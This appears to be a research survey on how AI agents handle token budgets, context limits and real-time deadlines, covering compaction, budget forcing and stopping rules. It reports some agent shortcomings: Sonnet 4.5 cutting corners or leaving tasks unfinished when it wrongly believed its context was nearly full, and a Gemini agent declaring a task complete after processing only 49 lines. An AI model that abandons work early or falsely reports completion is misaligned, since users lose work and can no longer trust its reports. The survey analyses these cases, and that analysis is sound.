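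Sub-agents gave the best result for Qwen3.5 and raised GLM-5.0 from 44.6% to 60.0% on BrowseComp, but for GLM-4.7 they came last among the seven methods on average. Xia and colleagues conclude that delegation suits models with strong agentic ability. Their evidence is thin, because Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 started only 1.2 points apart on BrowseComp. The difference may be whether a model has learned to delegate. The gain can also be small in a strong model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that sub-agents improved Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp result by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs.

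Compaction doesn't help every model either. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp regardless of the compaction budget. A summary can only help if it keeps the tokens the model will need, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that these are hard to identify in advance. The company's hosted agent service therefore stores the full log of a run outside the context window, where the agent can reread any part of it.

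### Discarding the uncertain runs

A harness can also run the same question several times without changing the context. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times and chose an answer by majority vote, from the shortest run, or from the run with the fewest turns. They also tried choosing only after discarding every run in which the model gave up or gave an uncertain answer. If that left no runs, they used all eight.

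Discarding raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the model and how the answer was chosen. The gains were largest where models gave up most. With majority voting on BrowseComp, Qwen3.5's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 62.3%. A single run with sub-agents reached only 54.0%, but it needs 57 tool calls, compared with about 174 for eight runs. Xia and colleagues also combined voting with both approaches and compared them at equal numbers of tool calls. The best context method did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, while plain repeated runs did as well or better on xbench-DeepSearch, where the models gave up less.

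How reliably a model's uncertainty signals a wrong answer depends on the questions. On BrowseComp, 74% of Qwen3.5's confident answers were right, compared with only 6% of its uncertain ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, two thirds of Qwen3.5's uncertain answers were right, as were 88% of GLM-4.7's. Discarding uncertain answers did no harm there because another of the eight runs could usually supply the same answer with confidence. A harness that ran each question only once and discarded uncertain answers would lose many correct ones. The method also requires access to the model's reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic usually encrypt, so the study covers only open models.

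### A wrong idea of the tokens left

The term "context anxiety" comes from Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Cognition had to redesign Devin, its software-writing agent, because the new model behaved differently from its predecessors. Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, even when it had plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

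A reminder at the start of the prompt did not stop this, so Cognition put reminders at both the start and the end. It then switched to a test version of the model with a million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The model behaved as though it had ample room and stopped taking shortcuts.

The trick makes sense because Anthropic gives Sonnet 4.5 a count of its remaining tokens, updated after each tool call. If the stated context window is a million tokens and the harness stops at 200,000, the count never falls below 800,000. This does not explain why the model underestimated its remaining tokens when it had a count to go by. Cognition is reporting from practice, not from an experiment, and gives no figures for how often the model stopped early or how much the larger window helped.

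As its context window filled, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more notes for itself, sometimes spending more tokens on them than on the problem. Cognition hoped the notes could replace some of its own compaction, but they could not, because the model left out details it later needed.

Anthropic ran into the same early stopping in its own coding harness. It found that compaction alone did not fix the problem, so the harness had to use context resets. In a reset, the agent writes a note with the state of the work and the next steps, and the harness gives the note to a new agent with an empty context. The resets worked, but they made the harness more complicated and every run slower and more expensive.

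Anthropic found the behaviour largely gone in the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, and dropped the resets, which had become what it elsewhere calls "dead weight". A workaround written for Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 may well be adding overhead today without any benefit.

### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the experimenters knew in advance how long a full answer had to be. They gave six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from 2 disks to 12, and asked for every move on its own line.

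Another model searched the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues counted a failure as driven by anxiety if the model gave up on the problem with such a statement. They attributed the other failures to a lack of ability. The table lists these shares alongside each model's output limit and the length of a full answer for 12 disks.

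| Model | Failures driven by anxiety | Output limit (tokens) | Tokens for 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 53,000 |

The last column follows from the number of moves. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, and each move takes about 25 tokens with Claude's tokenizer and about 13 with the others. The full answer therefore takes about 102,375 tokens for Claude and 53,235 for the other models. A limit of 128,000 tokens would fit either answer, but only o4-mini had a limit that large. The Claude models could not have written the full answer, although Igbinedion and colleagues state that every problem was well within the limits. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi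 K2 Thinking would have had fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning.

So Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right when it objected that a 12-disk answer was too long. Judging by its accuracy at each size, these problems account for about 35% of its failures. But even if it cited length in all of them, it must also have cited length in more than half of its other failures, where the full answer needed at most 26,000 tokens. The model therefore does cite length when the answer is not too long, though less often than the table suggests.

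The detection is also rough. When checked against human labels on 50 pieces of reasoning, the detector wrongly flagged 21% of those without such a statement and missed 20% of those with one. Gemini's 5.1% could therefore consist entirely of false alarms.

Igbinedion and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same number of disks and found accuracy 15 points lower when the reasoning contained a complaint about length. Successful runs with a complaint used 54% more tokens than successful runs without one. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, accuracy was again lower in runs with a complaint, but the successful ones were shorter than those without. The increase in tokens may therefore be specific to the disk puzzle.

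### Whether the estimate causes the failure

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. As evidence, they report that models overestimated by 24% when they had complained about length and underestimated by 19% when they had not.

The timing of the estimate undermines this argument. The experimenters showed the model its completed answer and asked how many tokens it contained, not counting the reasoning. An estimate made after the model had finished can't have caused it to give up. It could still reflect an earlier misjudgement, but the model may just be bad at counting. Someone who counts badly tends to guess a middling number, which is too high for a short text and too low for a long one. If abandoned answers are short, such a model would overcount them even if it had never misjudged the task.

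The fine-tuning experiment is a better test, because it changed the behaviour and then measured accuracy. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on reasoning that led to correct solutions and contained no complaints about length. They trained it on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. With 7 disks, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy only rose from 3.3% to 6.7% (from one problem in 30 to two). With 5 disks, the rate of complaints fell from 28% to 12% and the model solved two more problems. If a false belief about length had been the main obstacle, removing half of the complaints should have raised accuracy more.

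Filtering the training examples helped. With 5 disks, the model trained on filtered examples scored 83.3%, compared with 76.7% for the untrained model and only 46.7% for a version trained on all correct solutions, including those with complaints. Neither trained version had seen small grids in training. On these, filtered training raised the score from 3.3% to 30.0%, but unfiltered training raised it to 23.3%, so most of the gain came from training on correct reasoning of any kind.

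Giving a model a false limit is the cleanest way to test the causal claim. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) did this with a small open coding model that repaired short programs. In one condition, the prompt stated a total budget of 1,532 tokens, but the harness allowed 40,000. The model repaired 76.5% of the programs in that condition, compared with 73.5% when the prompt named no budget. With the false budget, it used an average of 9,281 tokens, about six times the stated limit, so the limit seems to have had little effect.

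Telling the model about a limit that the harness did enforce did not help either. The model repaired 57.9% of the programs when told the limit, against 60.7% when the prompt instead contained an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A running countdown did no better than an irrelevant line repeated at every turn. Nabi and colleagues tested weak models on short tasks, so their result does not contradict what Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5 over hours of work, but it does show that a stated limit is not enough by itself to make a model stop early.

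The word "anxiety" implies more than this evidence supports. The conference summary of *Lost in Context* mentions self-doubt and teaching models to tackle problems confidently, but the experiments counted sentences, tokens and correct answers, which don't show whether a model feels anything. Cutting corners near a supposed limit and declining to print thousands of lines may also well have separate causes, though the word suggests a single condition. Sonnet 4.5, the model that gave rise to the term, was among the least likely to complain about length in the Hanoi test. People rarely write out 4,095 moves, so a model trained on human text may have learned to write "and so on" instead.

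### Carrying on when the task is lost

Models also make the opposite mistake and expect to finish tasks they will fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, on a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run without enforcing a budget. Then they replayed it and, at every turn, asked the same model to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to say that the task had become impossible. This avoids the timing problem in the Hanoi study, because the model makes its forecast before it sees the rest of the run.

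On all four tasks, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became sharply more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little.

Even late warnings can save tokens. Stopping each run as soon as the model labeled it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would have been largest for GPT-5.2, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate, at 6.6% of the checkpoints in successful runs. They would have been smallest for Opus 4.7, which had a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. In the search task, the runs were so short that stopping early would have saved almost nothing.

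Lin and colleagues then trained a small model to make better forecasts. Its accuracy in predicting whether the puzzle was still solvable rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the amount was harder, and after further training only 47% of its predicted ranges contained the true figure. Training on one task also transferred poorly to another.

A model can give up on a search too early and still have little idea of what finishing it would take, so these results don't contradict those of Xia and colleagues, whose agents quit searches they could have completed. Xia and colleagues watched what agents did after dozens of fruitless steps, whereas Lin and colleagues asked for a forecast of the resources needed.

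Newer models don't manage their budgets reliably either. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto et al., 2026) gave ten models jobs such as extracting details from millions of product listings, with 5 million tokens, ten hours and a tool for checking what remained. The budget was far too small for the model to read every item, so the agent had to build a program that used fewer tokens. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token cap, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. Four of the eight were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples one by one and soon used up the rest.

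The cap lowered some agents' scores considerably. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the cap, Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929. Guessing would score 0.5.

Another agent in the same study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stopped early because it misjudged the size of the task. It opened the input file, and the tool displayed 49 lines with a warning that there were more. The model ignored the warning, treated the 49 lines as the whole job, answered those items and declared the task complete with 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. Someone who saw only the unused tokens in a log could easily mistake this for context anxiety.

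### Letting the model decide when to compact

In most harnesses, compaction starts when the context reaches a set length, whatever the agent is doing. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) used the company's own harness and let the model choose when to compact. In their main test, the agent had to answer 90 questions about US government finances from a large collection of documents. They limited the context to sizes between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens to simulate much longer tasks.

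In the ordinary setup, the harness summarised the history when the context was 80% full and kept only the initial instructions and the ten latest events word for word. In the other setup, the model had a live gauge of its context use and could replace any stretch of its history with a summary, then later retrieve the original from an archive. The prompt advised the model to consider summarising only once the context was 85% full, and the harness sent a warning when it was nearly full.

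With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 21% to 56% when it managed its own context. Kimi K3 rose only from 41% to 43%, but it read 41% fewer tokens. The benefit shrank as the limit grew. On a set of machine-learning competitions, the benefit was small and appeared only at the tightest limits.

Claude Opus 5.5 gained nothing, and at small limits it did worse than under the ordinary arrangement. It compacted in 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other three models. When the harness warned it that the context was nearly full, it usually acknowledged the warning and submitted an answer, although it could have compacted and continued. This looks like the old behaviour of Sonnet 4.5, except that the context really was nearly full.

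Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" for yet another behaviour, compacting while there is still plenty of space. It appeared when they removed the advice to wait until the context was 85% full. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 then made its first summary at 29% instead of 84%, and Opus 5.5, which had almost never compacted, began at 16%. At this limit and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than under the ordinary arrangement, or roughly seven questions out of 90. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 had no comparable drop.

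Kimi K3's training may be part of the cause, since its makers penalised runs that went on too long. One sentence of advice was still enough to correct the timing, whereas telling a search agent to continue had not helped. The advice set a specific threshold, and the gauge showed when the model had reached it.

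## What happens when reasoning is cut short, or runs too long

If a model's reasoning budget is too small, it has to answer before it has worked the problem out, or it runs out of tokens and never answers. With a very large budget, a model sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and a long reply has more chances to fail before it arrives.

### Ways to enforce a budget

A hard cap on output can cut a model off in the middle of its reasoning and leave the user with no answer. With a forced answer, the harness instead ends the reasoning at the limit and makes the model answer from what it has written so far.

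The standard method of controlling how long a model reasons is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced in *s1* (January 2025) for a model they had trained on 1,000 worked problems. Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish thinking and turn to the answer. To shorten the reasoning, the harness inserts this marker early, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", so the model answers. To lengthen it, the harness blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it counted again and found three. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) combines the two techniques to reach an exact length. The harness keeps adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches the target, then lets it end.

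Asking for a certain length in the prompt works much less well than budget forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues tested each method at five settings. The model stayed within its limit at all five with budget forcing, and at two with a token limit in the prompt. It couldn't count its own tokens reliably, even after training on the task. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

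Even a limit that a builder sets through the provider's controls may not take effect. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sent requests to four reasoning models through a single service, OpenRouter, and logged how many thinking tokens each reply really used:

| Model | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 4,096 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
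| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed below every reasoning limit. For GPT-5.1, the service converted the limit into an effort level, and all three limits produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ran without an enforced limit, and 79% and 52% of their replies, respectively, exceeded the lowest one. A builder has to check the usage record to find out how much a model reasoned.

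Switching thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that with thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. The reasoning appeared in the answer, so the builder still pays for those tokens.

### Right, wrong or unfinished

At any budget, a reply has either finished with a right answer, finished with a wrong one, or not finished. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) analyse these outcomes as competing risks, a method medical statisticians use when patients may die of several causes and some are still alive at the end of the study.

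Let *R*(*B*) be the probability that the model has finished with a right answer within *B* tokens, *W*(*B*) the probability that it has finished with a wrong one, and *U*(*B*) the probability that it is still writing. The three add up to 1. Accuracy among finished answers is then

*A*(*B*) = *R*(*B*) / [*R*(*B*) + *W*(*B*)] = *R*(*B*) / [1 − *U*(*B*)]

This figure is tempting to report, because an unfinished reply contains no answer to mark. But it can mislead, since a different set of replies has finished at each budget. In an invented example, a model attempts 100 questions at two budgets:

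| Budget | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 27 | 3 | 70 | 90% |
| 4,000 tokens | 68 | 17 | 15 | 80% |

The model gave 41 more right answers with the larger budget, even though its result in the last column is worse. The questions it finishes early tend to be the easy ones, so a tight budget makes the finished answers look good.

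Jiang and colleagues show all three outcomes with a single problem, which asks for the smallest odd prime that divides 2019⁸ + 1. There is a shortcut: any such prime must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 16, so the first candidates are 17 and 97. A small model, Qwen3-8B, gave these three replies:

1. The first reply used the shortcut, checked the candidates and gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens.
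2. The second began with the same shortcut but made a slip in the arithmetic. It took the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 to be 13 instead of 33, rejected 97, and after 3,032 tokens answered 353, which does not divide the number.
3. The third tried small primes one by one and was still working on 43 when it hit the cap of 4,096 tokens. The shortcut would have ruled out 43 immediately.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, only the first reply would have finished, and accuracy among finished answers would have been 100%. At 4,096 tokens, that accuracy was 50%. The model had one right answer out of three at both budgets.

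Jiang and colleagues then collected ten replies from each of ten model configurations to 2,787 competition maths problems. They used these to estimate the chance, at each point, that an unfinished reply would end next with a right answer, and the chance that it would end next with a wrong one. In every configuration, the chance of ending with a right answer rose early and then declined. Letting a reply continue is therefore less promising late than it was earlier, but some replies still reach right answers after the peak, so the peak is not the best place to cut them off.

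The weaker models, from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, mostly finished with wrong answers, while stronger ones such as Qwen3.6 more often ran out of tokens. A larger token budget may help a model that runs out, but not one that has already finished with a wrong answer. Gemma4-31B had the highest rate of right answers and rarely hit the cap, so better models don't necessarily run out of tokens more often.

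### Answering from unfinished reasoning

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well models do when they have to answer early. The researchers tested seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model reasoned to the end once, and the researchers then cut the saved text at various lengths. If the model had finished within that length, its own answer counted. Otherwise, it had to choose an option based on the unfinished reasoning.

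They also gave the last 1,000 or so tokens of the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev picks from a fixed list of options without writing any text, which makes it very cheap and fast. The table gives averages over all 35 combinations of model and question set:

| Tokens of reasoning | Accuracy of forced answers | Accuracy with Jev answering | Cost of forced answers, as a share of the full run |
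|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% | 5% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 75.2% | 31% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% | 38% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% | 88% |

The models scored 76.9% when their reasoning was not cut short. The first 500 tokens of reasoning raised the accuracy of forced answers by 12 points. Extending the reasoning from 1,500 to 16,000 tokens added only 5 more points and more than doubled the cost.

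These averages understate how much accuracy falls on the questions where reasoning is cut short, because they include many runs that had already finished. At 1,500 tokens, the researchers cut off about 42% of the runs. The average loss of 5 points therefore implies a loss of roughly 12 points on those questions, where forced answers were right only 56% of the time.

The loss also depends on the subject. With 1,500 tokens, forced answers scored 94.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 95.1% for full reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 72.9% compared with 88.3%. A developer who tested a token budget only on medical questions could miss a 15-point loss on science questions.

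Models that write long reasoning tend to cope better with being cut short, because they often reach the answer early and then check it or solve the problem again. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the s1 model could still give correct answers with a third of its usual output. Models with short outputs began to fail when the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed.

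### What a second model adds

With 1,500 tokens of reasoning, Jev was 4.1 points more accurate than the models that had written the reasoning, and 8.6 points more accurate on the questions that were cut short. One possible reason is that Jev read only the end of the reasoning, while most of the forced answers drew on all of it. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving Jev and the models the same last 1,000 tokens. On the questions in this test, the gap shrank only from 8.4 to 8.0 points.

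Jev may owe much of its lead to its own ability to answer the questions. With no reasoning to read, it scored 68.0%, nearly 15 points more than the other models did when they had to answer immediately. So its lead doesn't show that the unfinished reasoning contained the right answer and the reasoning models failed to use it.

A comparison with another reader supports this. Wang and colleagues also gave the reasoning to GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, through both an interface that only picks options and its ordinary text interface. On questions that Jev and Luna, through either interface, had all got wrong unaided, each got about 34% right after reading the end of the completed reasoning. After reading a window from the first tenth of the reasoning, Jev kept 97.8% of the answers it already had right, while Luna kept 96.5% or 94.6%, depending on the interface.

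The way the harness forces an answer also matters. For five of the seven models, it sent a new request with thinking switched off and the unfinished reasoning pasted in, and Jev's lead was only 2.9 points. For the other two, it closed the reasoning block and started the answer with "Answer:", much as in budget forcing. One of these, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 59.9%, compared with 70.0% with full reasoning and the 70.2% Jev got from the cut text. A different way of forcing the answer might have recovered some of that loss.

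Jev also needs a list of options to choose from, so these results don't apply to open-ended questions. A builder may not need to cut reasoning at all. GPT-6 Luna at low effort, answering on its own, cost less than Jev combined with any of the seven models cut at 1,500 tokens, and it was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. Raising Luna's effort did not always help. On a hard medical set, it scored 53.4% at low effort with 331 tokens per question, and 53.0% at high effort with 924.

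### When more reasoning does not help

Budget forcing can also make a model reason for longer than it otherwise would. Muennighoff and colleagues used it to raise s1's score on the 30 problems of AIME, a maths competition, in 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The gains levelled off after the harness added "Wait" six times, and adding it too often could trap the model in a loop.

Wu examined cutting reasoning short and extending it with "Wait" separately, and found that nearly all of the apparent link between tokens and accuracy came from cutting reasoning short. Adding "Wait" left most answers unchanged and made some switch back and forth. In one example, a model first answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after the next. To benefit from the method, the harness would need a way to identify right answers without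 the model, so that it could stop at one.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied this effect, which researchers call overthinking, in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They made two older models with 32 billion parameters reason for exact lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens and compared the answers. On one counting problem, a model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had changed the answer to 198, after reasoning that it might have overcounted. The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer turned wrong. In 54, the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer, and in 16 it had tried another method and made a mistake.

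The best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level of a standard maths test and 7,500 for the hardest, so a single budget for every question will be too large for some and too small for others.

It is less clear how often overthinking does more harm than good. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also report that from about 7,000 tokens onwards, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This does not fit their accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 43 answers that became right and 61 that became wrong, yet accuracy rose by about a point. The individual cases show that overthinking happens, but the 7,000-token threshold is not reliable.

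Another objection is that the model had tried to stop and the harness made it continue. To answer this, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 replies that ran past 8,000 tokens without forcing, and found that accuracy fell with length in those too. But harder problems need longer reasoning, so long replies would be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning did no harm. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a similar pattern in s1 and suspected that the short replies were on the right track from the start.

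Newer models seem to benefit from more effort, although the gains shrink. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a Meta benchmark of 820 everyday reasoning problems, tested 11 models at several effort levels. Going from low to high effort helped on average for every kind of problem compared, most with puzzles, planning and reasoning about time, and least with questions that depend on knowledge. The highest level added almost nothing for GPT 5.4 Pro. These models choose how long to reason at each level, which may explain why they do better than models that a harness forces to keep reasoning.

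Some mistakes persist however much a model reasons, at least within the range Kraishan tested. The study measured six biases known from human psychology, using five management scenarios for each. None of the models became reliably less susceptible to these biases as it reasoned more. But five scenarios per bias is a small sample, and average use stayed below about 3,400 tokens, so a much larger budget might still help. One of the biases was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Anchoring shifted the models' answers by an average of 16% of the answer scale. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring slightly in all five anchoring scenarios, which are too few to be sure of the effect.

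High effort can also result in an empty reply. In Patel and colleagues' tests, a typical configuration returned an empty reply in about 1% of attempts, but a few of the highest-effort configurations did so in 8% to 13%. Long replies are more likely to hit a timeout, a server error or the end of the context window. GPT 5.4's average score fell from 0.620 at its high setting to 0.616 at its highest because it failed more often.

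Patel and colleagues count empty replies as missing data, which puts the highest setting just ahead. This makes sense for comparing how capable the models are, but it leaves out failures that a customer would experience, as does accuracy among finished answers. The lower figure, which includes those failures, is more useful for choosing a setting.

### Deciding when to stop

An ideal stopping rule would end the reasoning as soon as more of it would no longer improve the answer. Since nobody can observe that directly, each rule relies on some other signal:

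| Signal | When the rule stops the reasoning | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The question | At a budget chosen before the model starts | Results from earlier questions |
| Stability | When the interim answer stays the same from one check to the next | A way to obtain interim answers |
| Confidence | When the leading answer's probability passes a threshold | Token probabilities or a second model |
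| Completeness | When a second model judges that the reasoning has settled | Readable reasoning |
| Hesitation | When phrases such as "let me reconsider" pile up or the interim answer keeps changing | Readable reasoning |

Jiang and colleagues use the first signal. Their software reads each question and chooses a model and a budget for that question. At assumed prices, this cut the average cost by 53% compared with a strong reference, while the share of questions answered correctly within the budget fell from 97.3% to 96.4%.

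Wang and colleagues tested rules based on the next three signals, with Jev checking the reasoning every 500 tokens. One rule stopped the reasoning when Jev's confidence was high and its choice matched the one at the previous check. Another stopped it when Jev judged that the reasoning had settled on an answer and more was unlikely to help. They compared both rules with a plain cap on reasoning length, tuned separately for each model and question set. Jev gave the answer whenever a rule or the cap ended the reasoning.

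| Rule | Cost saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned cap alone | 63.3% | −0.13 points |
| Confident and stable | 68.8% | −0.42 points |
| Settled, with little to gain | 68.7% | −0.61 points |
| Either of the two | 70.8% | −0.62 points |

Most of the saving came from the tuned cap. Choosing the best rule for each case raised the saving to 71.3%, but a rule ended the reasoning in only 27% of those runs. The rest finished naturally or reached the cap.

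The rules were also riskier on hard questions. The researchers chose settings that lowered accuracy by at most one point on the tuning questions. On new GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the best-rule policy and by 0.8 with the tuned cap. The savings are estimated from recorded runs, so a live system that has to cancel requests midway might save less.

Hesitation, meaning frequent changes in the interim answer, is the least certain signal. Zhou and colleagues report that it was the best single warning that a right answer was about to turn wrong. When they combined all their warning signs and used a threshold that caught 80% of such cases, 76% of the warnings were correct. But the study's counts of changed answers conflict with its accuracy figures, so someone should test hesitation again before relying on it.

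Builders can't apply most of these rules to leading commercial models, because OpenAI and Anthropic usually encrypt the reasoning. For those models, the practical choice is to tune a cap on reasoning or lower the effort level.

### Skipping the reasoning

When the token budget is very small, a model may do better if it skips the separate reasoning. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They filled its reasoning block with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so the model went straight to writing its solution. With about 700 tokens, it solved 51.3% of a set of competition maths problems this way, compared with 28.9% when it reasoned normally and had to answer at the limit.

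Skipping the reasoning block generally gave better results than normal reasoning at budgets below about 3,000 tokens. By about 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning did better on a single attempt. On programming problems, normal reasoning did better even at small budgets. Ma and colleagues think this is because skipping saved few tokens there. On two sets of formal proofs, where the researchers set no budget, skipping matched full reasoning with less than a third of the tokens.

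Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their models scored 53.4% with no reasoning and 65.5% after only 500 tokens. The results differ because Wang and colleagues' models had to name an option almost immediately, while Ma and colleagues' model could still write out a solution step by step, skipping only the exploring and double-checking that usually come first. With 700 tokens, a direct solution often reaches an answer, while a longer search usually hits the limit first.

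Forbidding models to show any working does more harm. When Lei and colleagues strictly told five models to give only the answer to open-ended questions, the share of answer-only replies rose from almost none to about 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable, but the models already had thinking switched off, so the comparison doesn't show what full reasoning would have added. When tokens are limited and the question is open-ended, it is better to ask for a brief worked solution than a bare answer.

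Short solutions also make it practical to run several attempts at once. Ma and colleagues ran many short attempts in parallel on formal proofs, where software can check each one, and kept any that passed. This solved more problems than normal reasoning, in a seventh of the time and with a quarter of the tokens.

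## Deadlines in real time

A deadline counts seconds, not tokens, and a model can't see how many seconds its tokens take.

### Why a model has no clock

A model works from a sequence of tokens, each with a position number. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) points out that position doesn't measure elapsed time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a commercial service and 20 seconds on a home computer. The text is the same in all three cases, so the model can't tell from it how much time has passed.

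The harness can report the time in the text, such as with a timestamp or the result of a clock tool, but the model has no measure of the time that passes between readings. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to work on a hard question for 75 seconds and gave it a clock it could call. In one run, the model reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, wrote that it wanted to pace itself against the 75 seconds, and answered after 15 minutes.

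Models are also poor at estimating their own speed. Garikaparthi asked four of them how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too high, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too high. The other two, both small open models, tended to guess too low, and their guesses had no clear relation to the real times. GPT-5's estimates seem to have depended on how hard a task sounded. In 11 pairs where the task labelled harder finished sooner, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice.

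Models can treat the length of a text as a rough substitute for a clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that they can use it to judge which of two conversations took longer. Agents rely more on explicit time cues, such as timestamps in log files. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol how long its finished runs had taken, its typical error was a factor of 1.07. After they removed the time cues from the record, the error grew to a factor of 5.4, mostly because of short exam questions. The stripped record also left out the model's reasoning, so the model had less text to judge by.

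Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to meet real-time deadlines. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the environment does not change until the model acts. A model trained that way loses nothing by thinking longer.

### Negotiating against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether models adapt as a deadline approaches. Two copies of the same model, playing a hiring manager and a job candidate, negotiated over salary, holiday, starting date and four other issues. Each side had a private table showing how many points every option was worth to it, and the tables allowed trades that benefited both. Either side could accept an offer, make a new one or walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

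The pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the harness also deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, and the prompts explained this rule. In one condition, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, each message also came with the remaining time, such as "137 seconds left".

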